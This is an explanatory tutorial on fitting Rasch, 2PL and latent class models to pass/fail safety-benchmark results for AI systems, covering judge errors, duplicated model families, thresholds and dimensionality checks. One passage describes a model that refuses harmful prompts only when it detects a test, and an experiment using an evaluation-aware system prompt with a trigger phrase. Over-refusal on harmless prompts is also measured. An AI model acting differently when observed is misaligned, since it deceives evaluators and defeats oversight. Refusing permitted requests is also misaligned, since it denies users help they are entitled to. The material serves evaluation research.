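# Mixed Rasch and latent class models for pass/fail safety tests of AI systems

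## What a pass rate, an ability scale and a behavioural class each claim

Mixed Rasch models and latent class models are statistical models for tables of passes and failures. They come from psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and questionnaires, where two people can get the same total score in quite different ways. Safety tests of AI systems produce the same kind of table. An evaluator sends a language model hundreds of prompts, many of them requests for help with something harmful, marks each response as safe or unsafe, and publishes the share of safe responses.

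That share is a pass rate. An evaluator could instead use the same table to estimate each system's position on an ability scale, or to group systems that behave alike into classes. Each summary rests on a different assumption about why systems pass and fail.

### The table of results and its average

In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, the response matrix has one row for each system and one column for each item. A system here is an AI model and the settings it is tested under. For an agent, which acts through software tools, the row represents the model and that software, because both affect the result. An item is one test prompt, and each entry is 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.

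What counts as a pass depends on the test. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. On the benchmarks made of harmful requests, a pass, scored 1, generally meant that the model refused. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, it meant that the model answered, and on TruthfulQA it meant that the model answered truthfully.

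A system's pass rate is the average of its row of pass/fail results. Computing it requires no theory, but Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that reading it as a measurement assumes one. That theory is classical test theory, in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. In practice, every item then counts equally, so it makes no difference which ones a system failed.

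In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour, and described the problem of interpreting its scores in terms of data, claim and warrant. The data are a model's passes, which the score counts. The claim that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently needs a warrant that one tendency drives the responses to all the prompts. Averaging a model's results cannot supply that warrant, because an average can be calculated for any set of passes and fails.

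### One scale for all systems

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, turns the warrant into something that data can contradict. Each system has one number, its ability, and each item has one number, its difficulty. The chance of a pass depends only on the gap between them:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it with probability 0.50. The probability is 0.73 when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 0.88 at two units above, and 0.12 at two units below. The units are log-odds, so each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.7 on every item. The comparison between two systems therefore doesn't depend on which items an evaluator uses. All of this requires each item to have the same difficulty for every system.

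A pass probability of 0.88 can mean that one system passes an item in 88% of repeated runs, or that 88% of systems of a given ability pass it. In human testing a person meets each item essentially once, so nobody observes the probability directly. AI evaluators can put the same prompt to a system many times, with random sampling switched on, and count the passes, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains. Most safety tables do not contain such repeats. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, collected one response per model and item, with the sampling randomness set to zero. In a table like that, 0.88 is more naturally read as the share of systems that pass.

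"Ability" is an awkward word here, because a system that fails a refusal item seldom lacks the skill to refuse. The scale measures a tendency to respond safely. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the term "latent safety ability" but defines it as a summary of safety-aligned behaviour, not of correctness against a ground truth. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish ability from tendency more sharply. They argue that more of a capability always helps, whereas too much or too little of a propensity (a systematic tendency) can do harm, and they replace the ever-rising Rasch-type curve with a hill-shaped one. The rising curve is still reasonable for a test made only of harmful requests, because there a stronger tendency to refuse can only add passes. Excessive refusal shows up on other tests, so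 a high position on a refusal scale does not establish good conduct in general. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with high ability on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another refusal test, tended to have low ability on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

The model's final assumption is local independence, which means that once a system's ability is fixed, its responses to different items are independent. The probability of a whole row is therefore the product of the probabilities of its entries. Passes on different items are still correlated across systems, because systems with a high ability tend to pass all of them, but the model assumes that ability explains all of this correlation. Items built on the same scenario or prompt template can violate the assumption, since a system that misreads the scenario may fail them all.

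### Why the total score is enough under the Rasch model

Multiply out the probabilities for one system's row, and the result has a simple form:

P(row) = exp(ability × S − D) / C

S is the number of items passed, D is the sum of those items' difficulties, and C depends on the system's ability and all the item difficulties but not on which items the system passed. If two systems answered the same items and have the same S, the probabilities of their rows can differ only through D. Because D does not depend on ability, the ratio of the two probabilities is the same at every ability, so the ability that makes one row most probable also makes the other most probable. Both systems therefore get the same ability estimate, whichever items they passed. Statisticians say that the total score is sufficient for ability.

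Under the Rasch model, once we know how many items a system passed, knowing which ones it passed tells us nothing more about its ability. If two items have difficulties −2 and +2 and a system passes exactly one of them, the probability that it passed the easier one is 0.98, however safe or unsafe the system is. If many systems pass only the harder item, the sensible conclusion is that the model is wrong about those systems or about the items.

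Conversely, if the chance of a pass rises with ability minus difficulty and depends on nothing else, and if the total score is sufficient, then the curve relating the two must be logistic, which gives the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that evaluators should test whether the Rasch model fits before they trust an average score.

On safety tests it often does not fit. The usual next step is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, which gives each item a discrimination as well as a difficulty:

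P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A high discrimination means the chance of a pass rises steeply around the item's difficulty, so the item sharply separates safer systems from less safe ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of their eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight.

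Under the 2PL, the sufficient statistic for ability is no longer the plain total but a weighted total, in which each passed item counts in proportion to its discrimination. Suppose a test has two items of difficulty 0, the first with discrimination 2 and the second with discrimination 0.5. A system that passes only the first item gets an ability estimate of about +0.86, and a system that passes only the second gets about −0.86, although both have a pass rate of 50%.

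The 2PL fixes one fault of the pass rate but not another, because each item still has a single difficulty and a single discrimination for all systems. As long as the discriminations are positive, a system with more ability has a better chance of passing each item. Two systems therefore do not fit on this scale if each does better than the other on a different half of the test.

### Classes instead of a scale

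The simple latent class model drops the ability scale. Each system belongs to one of a small number of unobserved classes, and within a class each item has the same pass probability for every member. Responses are independent given the class, which is local independence with class in place of ability. The probability of a row is its average probability across the classes, weighted by class size. The classes can differ in which items are hard. The independence assumption is as fragile here as it is on a scale, and *Beyond Local Independence (2026)*, a statistical paper on relaxing it, describes it as often violated in practice.

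Fixed probabilities are also a severe restriction, because they don't allow members of the same class to differ in degree. Rost's 1990 paper, *Rasch Models in Latent Classes*, showed the effect on a ten-item physics test taken by 869 adults. With two or three classes, the analysis did little more than separate high scorers from low scorers, and the items kept the same order of difficulty in every class. When Rost allowed a fourth class, the middle group split into people who found the theoretical items easier and people who found the practical ones easier. The other two classes still served only to account for the highest and lowest scorers.

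Rost's mixed Rasch model uses a separate Rasch scale for each latent class, so item difficulties are the same for all systems in a class but differ between classes. Systems in the same class can still differ in ability. The model reduces to the ordinary Rasch model when there is only one class, and to the simple latent class model when all systems within each class have the same ability.

On the physics data, two classes were now enough to bring out the contrast between theory and practice.

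### Two classes with the same pass rate

In an invented example, half of the items on a safety test are direct harmful requests, and the other half embed the request in a longer context, such as a story or a document. HarmBench has both kinds. Stewart and colleagues count 199 direct requests and 99 contextual ones, with the remaining items about copyright. The systems in the example fall into two classes of equal size, and every system has ability 0. For class 1, direct items have difficulty −2 and contextual items have difficulty +2. For class 2, these difficulties are reversed.

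| | Direct items: difficulty | Direct items: P(pass) | Contextual items: difficulty | Contextual items: P(pass) | Pass rate on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | −2 | 0.88 | +2 | 0.12 | 50% |
| Class 2 | +2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Both classes pooled | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

On a test of 100 items, a typical class 1 system passes 44 of the 50 direct items and 6 of the 50 contextual ones. A typical class 2 system passes 6 direct items and 44 contextual ones. Both pass 50 items in total, so they have the same pass rate and the same ability estimate on a single Rasch scale. That scale would also give every item the same difficulty. An evaluator who trusted it would expect each system to have a 50% chance of passing each item, which is badly wrong for every system and every item in the example.

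In 1990, Rost constructed a similarly misleading example with simulated data from 1,800 test-takers on ten items. The test-takers formed two equal groups, and the order of item difficulty in one group was the reverse of that in the other. Between 879 and 922 test-takers passed each item, and the single-scale item parameters all lay between −0.07 and 0.05, so the items looked about equally difficult in any item-by-item summary.

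The classes show up in the combinations of items that systems pass. If responses to two direct items were unrelated across the pooled systems, 25% of systems would pass both. In the example, 39.5% do. For one direct and one contextual item, 10.5% pass both. Responses are independent within each class, so this association comes entirely from mixing the classes, and a mixture model uses it to distinguish them.

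Equal pass rates also depend on the test's mix of items. If the two classes stay the same but the test uses HarmBench's proportions, about two direct items for each contextual one, class 1 passes 63% and class 2 passes 37%. A leaderboard would rank class 1 clearly above class 2, although only the designers' mix of prompts has changed.

The two classes have equal abilities only by convention. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, and both classes have ability 0 here because difficulties are set to average zero within each class. If an evaluator instead set the difficulty of direct items to −2 for both classes, class 2 would have ability −4 and its contextual items would have difficulty −6. Every pass probability would stay the same, but class 2 would look far less safe than class 1. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show more generally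 that responses alone cannot separate a shift in a group's ability from a matching shift in all its item difficulties. The difference in difficulty between direct and contextual items within each class is the same under any convention.

### What "hidden classes" can mean

Suppose an evaluator sees a row with 44 passes on direct items and 6 on contextual ones. "Hidden classes" could refer to at least three explanations of this pattern, and they need different models.

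There may be different kinds of system. Perhaps some developers trained their systems on bare harmful requests and others on disguised ones, and each system's behaviour consistently reflects its training. The mixed Rasch model was designed for this case. Baghaei and Carstensen (2013), in *Fitting the Mixed Rasch Model to a Reading Comprehension Test*, found a similar split among people. A model with two classes of about equal size best fitted the results of 1,024 Iranian school students on a 20-item English test. One class found the ten items on short passages relatively easier, and the other found the ten items on long texts relatively easier, with two small exceptions.

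Alternatively, every system may have several traits. Resistance to direct requests and resistance to contextual ones could be separate traits that vary by degree, with the 44-and-6 system high on one and low on the other. Other systems would then fall between the extremes, with scores such as 40 and 25 or 30 and 30, and any line between "classes" would be arbitrary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe safety benchmarks this way. Three factors, which they name refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77% of the variance in the abilities of 134 models, and every model has a position on all three. The distinction between traits and classes is not sharp, since a class is also a second variable on which responses depend, but it takes only a few values.

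One system may also behave differently from one occasion to another. A system might treat bare harmful requests as test prompts and refuse them, but treat a request inside a story as ordinary use. It would produce the same 44 and 6, and might well comply with the direct requests on a day when nothing suggested a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues deliberately created a version of this with a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) that told a model it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In one variant, the instruction applied only when a trigger phrase appeared. Because the state of a single system changes in these cases, it would be a mistake to attach one label to its whole row. Jo and Wilson argue more generally that system prompts and context change AI behaviour systematically, whereas most theories of testing allow only for random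 error. Evaluators can remove part of the problem by giving each known system prompt its own row, but they cannot do that for a trigger they have not discovered.

A fitted mixture model does not show which of these is true. It estimates class sizes, item parameters and each system's probability of belonging to each class. The class numbers are arbitrary, and Wallin and Huang warn that statistical separation does not establish what the classes are. Unmodelled traits, a wrongly specified distribution of ability or a breach of local independence can all produce classes in the output. They add that classes may have the same item difficulties and differ only in how ability is distributed, in which case the items work the same way in every class.

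In the reading test, Baghaei and Carstensen took the classes to be readers proficient in short texts and readers proficient in long ones, working from the test's specifications without access to the items. They may be right, but the ten long-text items came from just two passages, with five questions on each, and questions on a shared passage commonly violate local independence. A student who happened to understand both passages would look like a member of the "long text" class without being a different type of reader. For AI systems, evidence that could show a statistical class to be a real kind of system has to come from outside the table of results: who trained the systems and how, what instructions they ran under, and whether the same split appears on new prompts.

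## Building the table of systems and test items

The two classes in the invented example were easy to see because every row was a separate system, every entry was a correct verdict, and no item was so easy that it couldn't distinguish between systems. Real tables of safety results rarely meet all these conditions. An evaluator's choices about rows, entries and items can make systems that behave alike appear to belong to different classes, or hide real differences between systems.

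### What counts as a row

A row can stand for a model, a saved version of a model (a checkpoint), a model under a particular system prompt, or a single run. Finer units give more rows, but this can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because mixture models treat each row as an independent draw from a population of systems, and many rows in AI tables come from the same model or closely related ones.

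Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The entries represented 869 distinct checkpoints but only 50 combinations of base family and model size. Families grow quickly because published models are easy to modify. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in a family that traces back to one checkpoint, Qwen 2.5-7B. Developers made its descendants by fine-tuning (training an existing model further) or merging (averaging the parameters of several models).

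Near-copies of a system can look like a latent class because they share the same unusual responses. Suppose one system departs from the common scale on ten items. The single scale gives each of those ten responses a probability of 0.5, while a class with its own difficulties would give each a probability of 0.9. Leaving class sizes aside, the separate class makes the system's row (0.9/0.5)^10, or about 357, times as probable. That is a small improvement for a model that needs a whole new set of item difficulties. But if the table contains 20 near-copies of the system, the same ten responses are counted 20 times, and the factor grows to about 10^51.

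The members of such a class do respond alike, but together they are evidence about one training history rather than 20. Paquin and Jain found that redundancy inflated statistical significance while leaving the correlations they rechecked almost unchanged. They also warn that it inflates any quantity counted over models, and class size is such a quantity. If 30% of systems belong to class 2, the reason may be only that developers like to fine-tune one particular model. Copies can also hide classes. If 143 of 160 rows come from one family, a real split among the other 17 has little effect on the fit.

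A model's name doesn't reliably show its ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) found that 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture fall into six unrelated groups, each descended from a different model trained from scratch. For closed models, evaluators usually have to infer ancestry from outputs alone. One method, PhyloLM, compares the first few characters that models produce when continuing a set of prompts, much as geneticists compare gene variants between populations. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied PhyloLM and a measure based on ordinary chat responses to 30 models, and the two methods ranked pairs of models differently. Similar outputs are therefore evidence of common ancestry but don't establish it.

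Any such comparison should use prompts from outside the safety test. Members of a real class get similar results on the test by definition, so an evaluator who used those results to identify and remove copies might remove the class.

One remedy is to limit each family's share of the rows. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, chose nine reference models with no more than three from any family. They left out two more models derived from DeepSeek-R1 because including them would have overrepresented one training recipe. Often the evaluator has to take whatever systems a leaderboard contains. Stewart and colleagues had 81 models for their HarmBench audit, of which 21 came from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and they caution that models from one developer share training pipelines. An evaluator with a table like this can keep every row for the main analysis,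 then refit with one system per family to check whether the class still appears.

The same caution applies to system prompts and repeated runs. Testing 30 models under three system prompts produces 90 rows but still covers only 30 models, and a class that contains only rows with one prompt reflects the effect of that prompt. Repeated runs of one configuration belong in one row, with each cell giving the number of passes on that item.

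Rows should also cover the same items. Stanford AIMS Lab cites LiveCodeBench, a programming test with 72 models and 1,055 problems. Only 88.8% of its cells have entries, because older models were tested on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. If an evaluator entered the blanks as failures, the older models would share a block of failures, and a mixture model could easily put them in a class of their own.

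### Turning a graded judgment into a pass

Many safety tests use an automated judge, a language model that grades other models' responses. HELM Safety, the public leaderboard that supplied the data for the HarmBench audit, uses two judges with a five-point rubric and averages their scores. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if the average was a perfect 1.0. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* also counts only the highest safety category as a pass, and acknowledges that this discards information about severity.

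The choice of pass/fail threshold can determine which latent classes the model finds. In the following invented example, systems from three developers all get a perfect score for refusing direct requests but differ in their usual score on contextual requests.

| | Usual score on contextual items | Pass needs 1.0 | Pass needs 0.75 | Pass needs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1.0 | pass | pass | pass |
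| Developer B | 0.75 | fail | pass | pass |
| Developer C | 0.5 | fail | fail | pass |

With the strict threshold, B and C form a class that fails contextual items. The middle threshold moves B into A's class, and the lowest leaves no classes. None of the three thresholds is wrong in itself, but an evaluator who reports only one should be able to explain why a score of 0.75 is or isn't a safety failure.

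A strict threshold also makes the table more sensitive to the judges' mistakes. If each of two judges independently marks down 5% of perfectly safe responses, a rule that requires full marks from both fails 9.75% of them. A model for graded scores would avoid the threshold, but Stewart and colleagues decided against one because it needs more parameters for every item, all estimated from the same small pool of systems.

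### When the judge's errors look like a class

Some errors by the judge do little harm to a search for classes. If the judge is too severe on one item for every system, that item looks harder. If it is too severe on one system across all items, that system looks less safe than it is, but no class is created. Errors are more harmful when severity depends on the combination of system and item, because they can make items look harder for some systems than for others, and mixture models use that pattern to identify classes.

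Suppose systems from two developers each refuse 90% of harmful requests about drugs. The first developer's systems refuse in one sentence, while the second's also explain the dangers, and the judge mistakes 40% of these longer refusals for harmful answers. The table then shows pass rates of 90% and 54% on drug items, with no difference on other topics. An evaluator who found two classes in this table would wrongly conclude that the second developer's systems refuse fewer harmful requests about drugs.

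Judges do make this kind of mistake. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compared a judge's labels with those of human annotators on 500 responses. The judge labelled 43 safe responses as unsafe and only 3 unsafe ones as safe. In all 43, the model clearly refused and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as prevention advice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every pairing of attack and model, and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the pairing. Since the attack is part of the item, this means that judge error depends on the combination of system and item, which can be mistaken for a latent class.

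Changing judges partway through a table is risky for the same reason. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, compared several judges with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, whereas ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 20 to 1 under one prompt, and by about 5 to 1 when the prompt included worked examples. Fanar's safety filter also kept it from grading some responses, disproportionately the violating ones, so missing entries in a table may not be random.

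The best protection against grading errors is to have people grade a sample of responses without knowing which system produced them. The sample should cover every combination of item type and system family, because an overall accuracy figure can hide a large error in one combination. An evaluator can also regrade the whole table with a second judge and check whether the same systems still group together.

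### One response or repeated trials

If the table has only one response per system and item, a surprising failure could reflect either chance or a stable weakness. To distinguish between them, Wang and colleagues ran each item 40 times on each of their nine models and recorded the number of passes.

They measure misfit with a squared standardised residual. This is the gap between the observed and predicted number of passes, divided by the standard deviation that chance would produce, and then squared. It averages about 1 when the model is right. If the true pass probability p differs from the prediction by some gap, its expected value over N trials is approximately

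1 + N × gap² / (p(1 − p))

When the predicted and actual pass probabilities differ by 0.3 near p = 0.5, a single response gives a mean-square fit statistic of 1.36, within the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that Rasch analysts usually accept. Forty trials give about 15, because a real gap in passes grows in proportion to the number of trials, while chance variation grows only with its square root. If the model predicts 20 passes in 40 and the system passes 32, the difference is 12, against a standard deviation of about 3.2. When the predicted probability is exactly 0.5, a single response cannot help detect the gap, because a pass and a failure are equally far from the prediction.

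The single-response measure can make a poor fit look good. On 183 instruction-following items, the residual, expressed on that scale, averaged about 1.01, which looks like a perfect fit. But when Wang and colleagues removed one model at a time and refitted the Rasch scale, the median shift in item difficulty was 0.123 log-odds units, compared with about 0.034 in data simulated from the fitted Rasch model. Chance alone doesn't explain the larger shift, but the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

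Classes can show up without repeated runs, through the combinations of items that systems pass. Repeated runs give more confidence about individual entries, and so about why a particular system seems to belong to a class. They don't add systems, though, and nine models are far too few to fit classes even if each is run 40 times. They also don't correct a biased judge, which may make the same mistake in all 40 runs and produce a misleadingly large residual.

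Testing nine models on 500 items, with 40 trials per item, takes 180,000 responses for each category of test. Wang and colleagues run 14 trials first and continue only with items on which at least one model passed some trials and failed others, which they estimate reduces the number of responses by 15% on average. This shortcut suits a single scale better than a search for classes, because it can discard items that some systems always pass and others always fail.

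### Items that nearly every system passes

If every system passes an item, its column of the table is all 1s. Every way of dividing the systems into classes explains that column equally well, so the item doesn't help identify the classes. Items with only a few failures help very little. Suppose 4 of 80 systems fail one item and 4 fail another. If the failures were unrelated, about 0.2 systems would be expected to fail both. One system failing both is more than expected, but it is weak evidence that the failures are related.

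Most systems now pass nearly all the items on many safety tests. In HELM Safety, Stewart and colleagues found mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful requests in XSTest. HarmBench, at 0.67, was the only one of the four refusal datasets with enough variation to analyse item by item. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team and 19 scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on HarmBench.

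According to the same paper, an ability scale can still separate these models, with estimates for the 67 ranging from 1.19 to 6.06. But judging errors could easily distort classes based on that spread. On a test of 1,000 items, pass rates of 0.957 and 0.999 correspond to 43 failures and 1, so a judge that wrongly failed about 4% of one model's safe responses could produce the whole difference. If a system has no failures, a mixture model has no information with which to classify it.

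Dropping saturated items is sensible, but a search for classes should drop only the items on which all, or nearly all, systems have the same result. Wang and colleagues keep an item only if at least one model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. They have a good reason, because if eight models always pass an item and the ninth always fails it, the Rasch model cannot determine the item's difficulty, even though the average of 0.89 looks informative. When the aim is to find classes, however, this rule discards some of the best evidence. In the invented example of direct and contextual requests, every true pass rate was 0.88 or 0.12, so an item would be kept only if some system's observed rate fell between 20% and 80% by chance.

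Short versions of a test raise a similar problem. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports a correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking using 17 of HarmBench's 400 items, chosen separately for each model. Class differences that don't affect the ranking have no influence on which items are chosen.

### Why item-level results have to be public

Outsiders cannot check any of this from published averages. In the invented example, every system and every item had a pass rate of 50%, so a report of both sets of averages would not have revealed the classes.

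*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish item content, test conditions, responses and scores. Its accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Each record stores the original item separately from the input the model received, includes the model's configuration, and can hold several scores for one response. These fields let an evaluator redefine the rows, move the threshold or change the judge.

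In one of the paper's examples, a task from the bAbI benchmark tests simple deduction by asking which animal another animal fears. The researchers grouped 1,000 items by how models' results on them varied together, and the three groups matched the correct answers almost perfectly: one for "sheep", one for "wolf", and one for "mouse" and "cat". Scores therefore partly reflected which animals a model tended to name, which an average can miss.

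The paper answers two objections to publication. The first is that published items may leak into training data and spoil the test, so the paper proposes restricting access or delaying release. The second is that publication takes work, but the responses already exist, so nobody has to run the models again. Safety tests add another difficulty because the responses themselves may be dangerous. A table of 1s and 0s with coded item names would reveal no prompts or responses and would be enough to fit a class model, but not to check the judge or interpret the classes.

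Data for safety benchmarks are currently limited. Of the 15 benchmarks that Stanford AIMS Lab lists under safety, security and red teaming, ten have no count of systems tested, and four of the other five cover fewer than 20 systems. HarmBench is one of the ten, and both studies above could analyse it only because HELM Safety publishes its own item-level scores.

### Checklist before fitting a model

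- Define a row, and record the model version, system prompt and any surrounding software for each one.
- Mark known relatives, and plan a second analysis with one system per family.
- Leave untested or ungraded cells blank, and note why they are blank.
- Use one judge and one grading prompt throughout, and have people check a sample from each combination of item type and system family.
- Build the table at two or more pass thresholds.
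- Repeat at least some items several times, and store the number of passes and trials.
- Count the items on which systems actually disagree, and drop only those with the same or nearly the same result for all.
- Keep the responses and the original grades, and release as much of the item-level table as safety allows.

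## Checking whether one ability scale fits the results

A single ability scale is the simplest model to try on a finished table of results. If it fits, an evaluator can report one number for each system and has little reason to look for classes. The scale fits if a system's results on different items have no systematic relationship once the model has accounted for ability. An evaluator can check this by looking at pairs of items, analysing all the correlations together, fitting models with more abilities, and comparing how well those models predict held-out responses.

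### Correlations left after removing ability

The first check uses the residuals from a fitted Rasch or 2PL model. The residual for each entry in the table is the actual result minus the predicted pass probability. If the model gives a system a 0.73 chance of passing an item, the residual is +0.27 for a pass and −0.73 for a failure. Psychometricians call the correlation between two items' residuals across all the systems Q3. If local independence holds, Q3 should be close to zero for every pair of items.

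The average correlation between item residuals should be slightly negative. Fitting the Rasch model sets each system's ability so that the predicted number of passes equals the actual number, so the system's residuals sum to zero. If n items have residuals of equal variance that sum to zero, their average correlation is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for a ten-item test and −0.01 for a 100-item test. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, cites −1/(n − 1) as the standard guidance.

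In the running example of direct and contextual requests, the single scale gives every system a 0.50 chance of passing every item, so every residual is +0.5 or −0.5. Because the residuals are equal in size, the correlation between two items is the share of systems on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Two direct items agree for 79% of systems, because a system that passes one usually passes the other, so their correlation is 0.79 − 0.21 = +0.58. A direct item and a contextual item agree for only 21% of systems, which gives −0.58. All 100 items look equally hard, and the correlations for the 4,950 pairs of items average almost zero. The misfit is visible only in individual pairs, or in a grid of correlations with the items sorted by type.

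The pattern of large correlations matters as much as their size. If two items share a story or template and correlate only with each other, their shared wording is the likely cause, and dropping one or merging the two may be enough. If the items form large blocks, with positive correlations within blocks and negative ones between them, a whole group of items depends on something the scale doesn't measure.

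There is no agreed cutoff for these correlations. One common rule flags a pair whose correlation exceeds the average by more than 0.2. The chiropractic survey accepted values from −0.37 to +0.26 as consistent with local independence, although the 0.2 rule would almost certainly have flagged the highest. A fixed cutoff is harder to defend for AI tables because they have few systems and many items. With 81 systems, chance alone gives a correlation a standard error of about 0.11. HarmBench's 398 usable items form 79,003 pairs, so nearly 3,000 of them would exceed +0.2 even if one scale fitted perfectly. It is safer to simulate many tables from the fitted model, compute the same correlations in each, and see how large the biggest ones get by chance.

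### Eigenvalues compared with random data

An eigenvalue analysis summarizes the correlations between all pairs of items, usually without first removing the effect of ability. It finds the weighted combination of items on which systems differ most, then repeats the search for further combinations, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Each combination's eigenvalue measures how much variation it accounts for, and the eigenvalues of a 100-item test add up to 100. A single trait should produce one large eigenvalue followed by many small ones.

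The running example has that profile, with a first eigenvalue of 58.4 and a value of 0.42 for each of the other 99. The test does have one dimension in a sense, but the weights in the first combination are positive for direct items and negative for contextual ones, so that combination measures the contrast between them and not a tendency to pass. An evaluator who only counted large eigenvalues would miss this. A 2PL model that allowed negative discriminations could reproduce the table exactly, with discriminations of +2 and −2 and every system at an ability of either +1 or −1. The signs of the weights are therefore worth checking before treating one large eigenvalue as support for a safety scale.

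An eigenvalue is large if it exceeds what random data would produce. In a table of 81 systems and 398 unrelated items, the biggest eigenvalue would be about 10, because with so few systems some items correlate by chance. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, generates random tables of the same shape and counts only the observed eigenvalues that exceed the random ones at the same rank. Stewart and colleagues did this for HarmBench, with random tables that also matched each item's pass rate. If the results reflected one trait plus noise, only the first eigenvalue should exceed the cutoff, but several more did.

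They rightly treat this as a screening result and not as a count of traits, because two items with different pass rates cannot correlate perfectly even if a single trait determines both. For pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the highest possible correlation is 0.33. Easy items therefore tend to group together, which can create an extra eigenvalue even without a second trait. Tables simulated from a fitted one-scale model contain the same effect, so they make a fairer comparison than tables of unrelated items.

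The number of systems also matters. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied a version of parallel analysis to 134 systems and 5,055 items, it allowed up to 22 components. They consider this an overcount caused by having far fewer systems than items, and note that the eigenvalues show two dominant components and a visible third step. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing.

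### Models with more than one ability

Multidimensional item response theory gives each system several abilities. With two, the 2PL becomes

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(slope 1 × ability 1 + slope 2 × ability 2 + intercept)))

An item's slopes measure how strongly it depends on each ability, and its intercept sets how easy it is overall. An exploratory model estimates every slope from the data. A confirmatory model sets most slopes to zero in advance so that, for example, direct items depend only on the first ability and contextual items only on the second. The evaluator fits models with one, two, three or more abilities and looks for the point where adding another no longer improves the fit much.

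Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a shortcut that suits a small pool of systems. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the eight resulting ability estimates for each of 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted badly. Its root mean square error of approximation, a measure of misfit, was 0.32, whereas 0.06 or less counts as a close fit. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. A second index, which compares the factor model with one in which the benchmarks are unrelated, passed its usual threshold of 0.95 only with three factors, when it rose from 0.88 to 0.97.

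The criteria did not all agree on the number of factors. One form of parallel analysis supported three and another supported two, while the misfit measure did not show a close fit for any number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion and use the three-factor model to describe the details. Their percentages refer to differences among eight benchmark-level abilities, not to individual responses, so 77% does not mean that the model predicts 77% of passes and failures.

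The shortcut assumes that each benchmark measures one ability. To test this, they also fitted exploratory models directly to the item-level table. A single dimension did clearly worse than more than one on both held-out prediction and BIC, a measure of fit that penalizes each added parameter. BIC was best with two dimensions. The item-level fit used up to about 25,000 parameters to describe 134 rows, which explains why they rely on the simpler analysis for their main results.

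Models with more than one ability dimension often fail to converge. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports two- and three-dimensional fits for 15 small benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, reasoning and coding. Its convergence check, R-hat, compares several independent runs of the fitting procedure and should be very close to 1. Only 3 of the 30 fits had a maximum R-hat below 1.1, and many were above 1.5. A high value doesn't prove that the benchmark has only one dimension. Rotating the axes of an exploratory model leaves every pass probability unchanged, so separate runs can produce different axes with the same predictions. But the abilities and item difficulties from a fit with a high R-hat aren't reliable enough to interpret.

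### Predicting held-out responses

A model with more abilities has more freedom to match the table it was fitted to, so the fairest test is to hide some responses, fit each model to the rest, and compare how well the models predict the hidden responses. The usual measure is log-loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result, averaged over all the hidden responses. Lower is better. A model that gave every response a 0.50 probability of passing would have a log-loss of 0.693, and one that used 0.67, the overall pass rate on HarmBench, would score about 0.63.

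Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the responses in their table of 81 AI models and 398 HarmBench items, using five different splits. For each split, they fitted every statistical model from 20 random starting points and kept the fit that best matched the visible responses.

| Model | Abilities | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 |
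| 2PL, exploratory | 2 to 10 | 0.282–0.287 |
| Rasch, with direct, contextual and copyright items separate | 3 | 0.263 |
| 2PL, with direct, contextual and copyright items separate | 3 | 0.258 |
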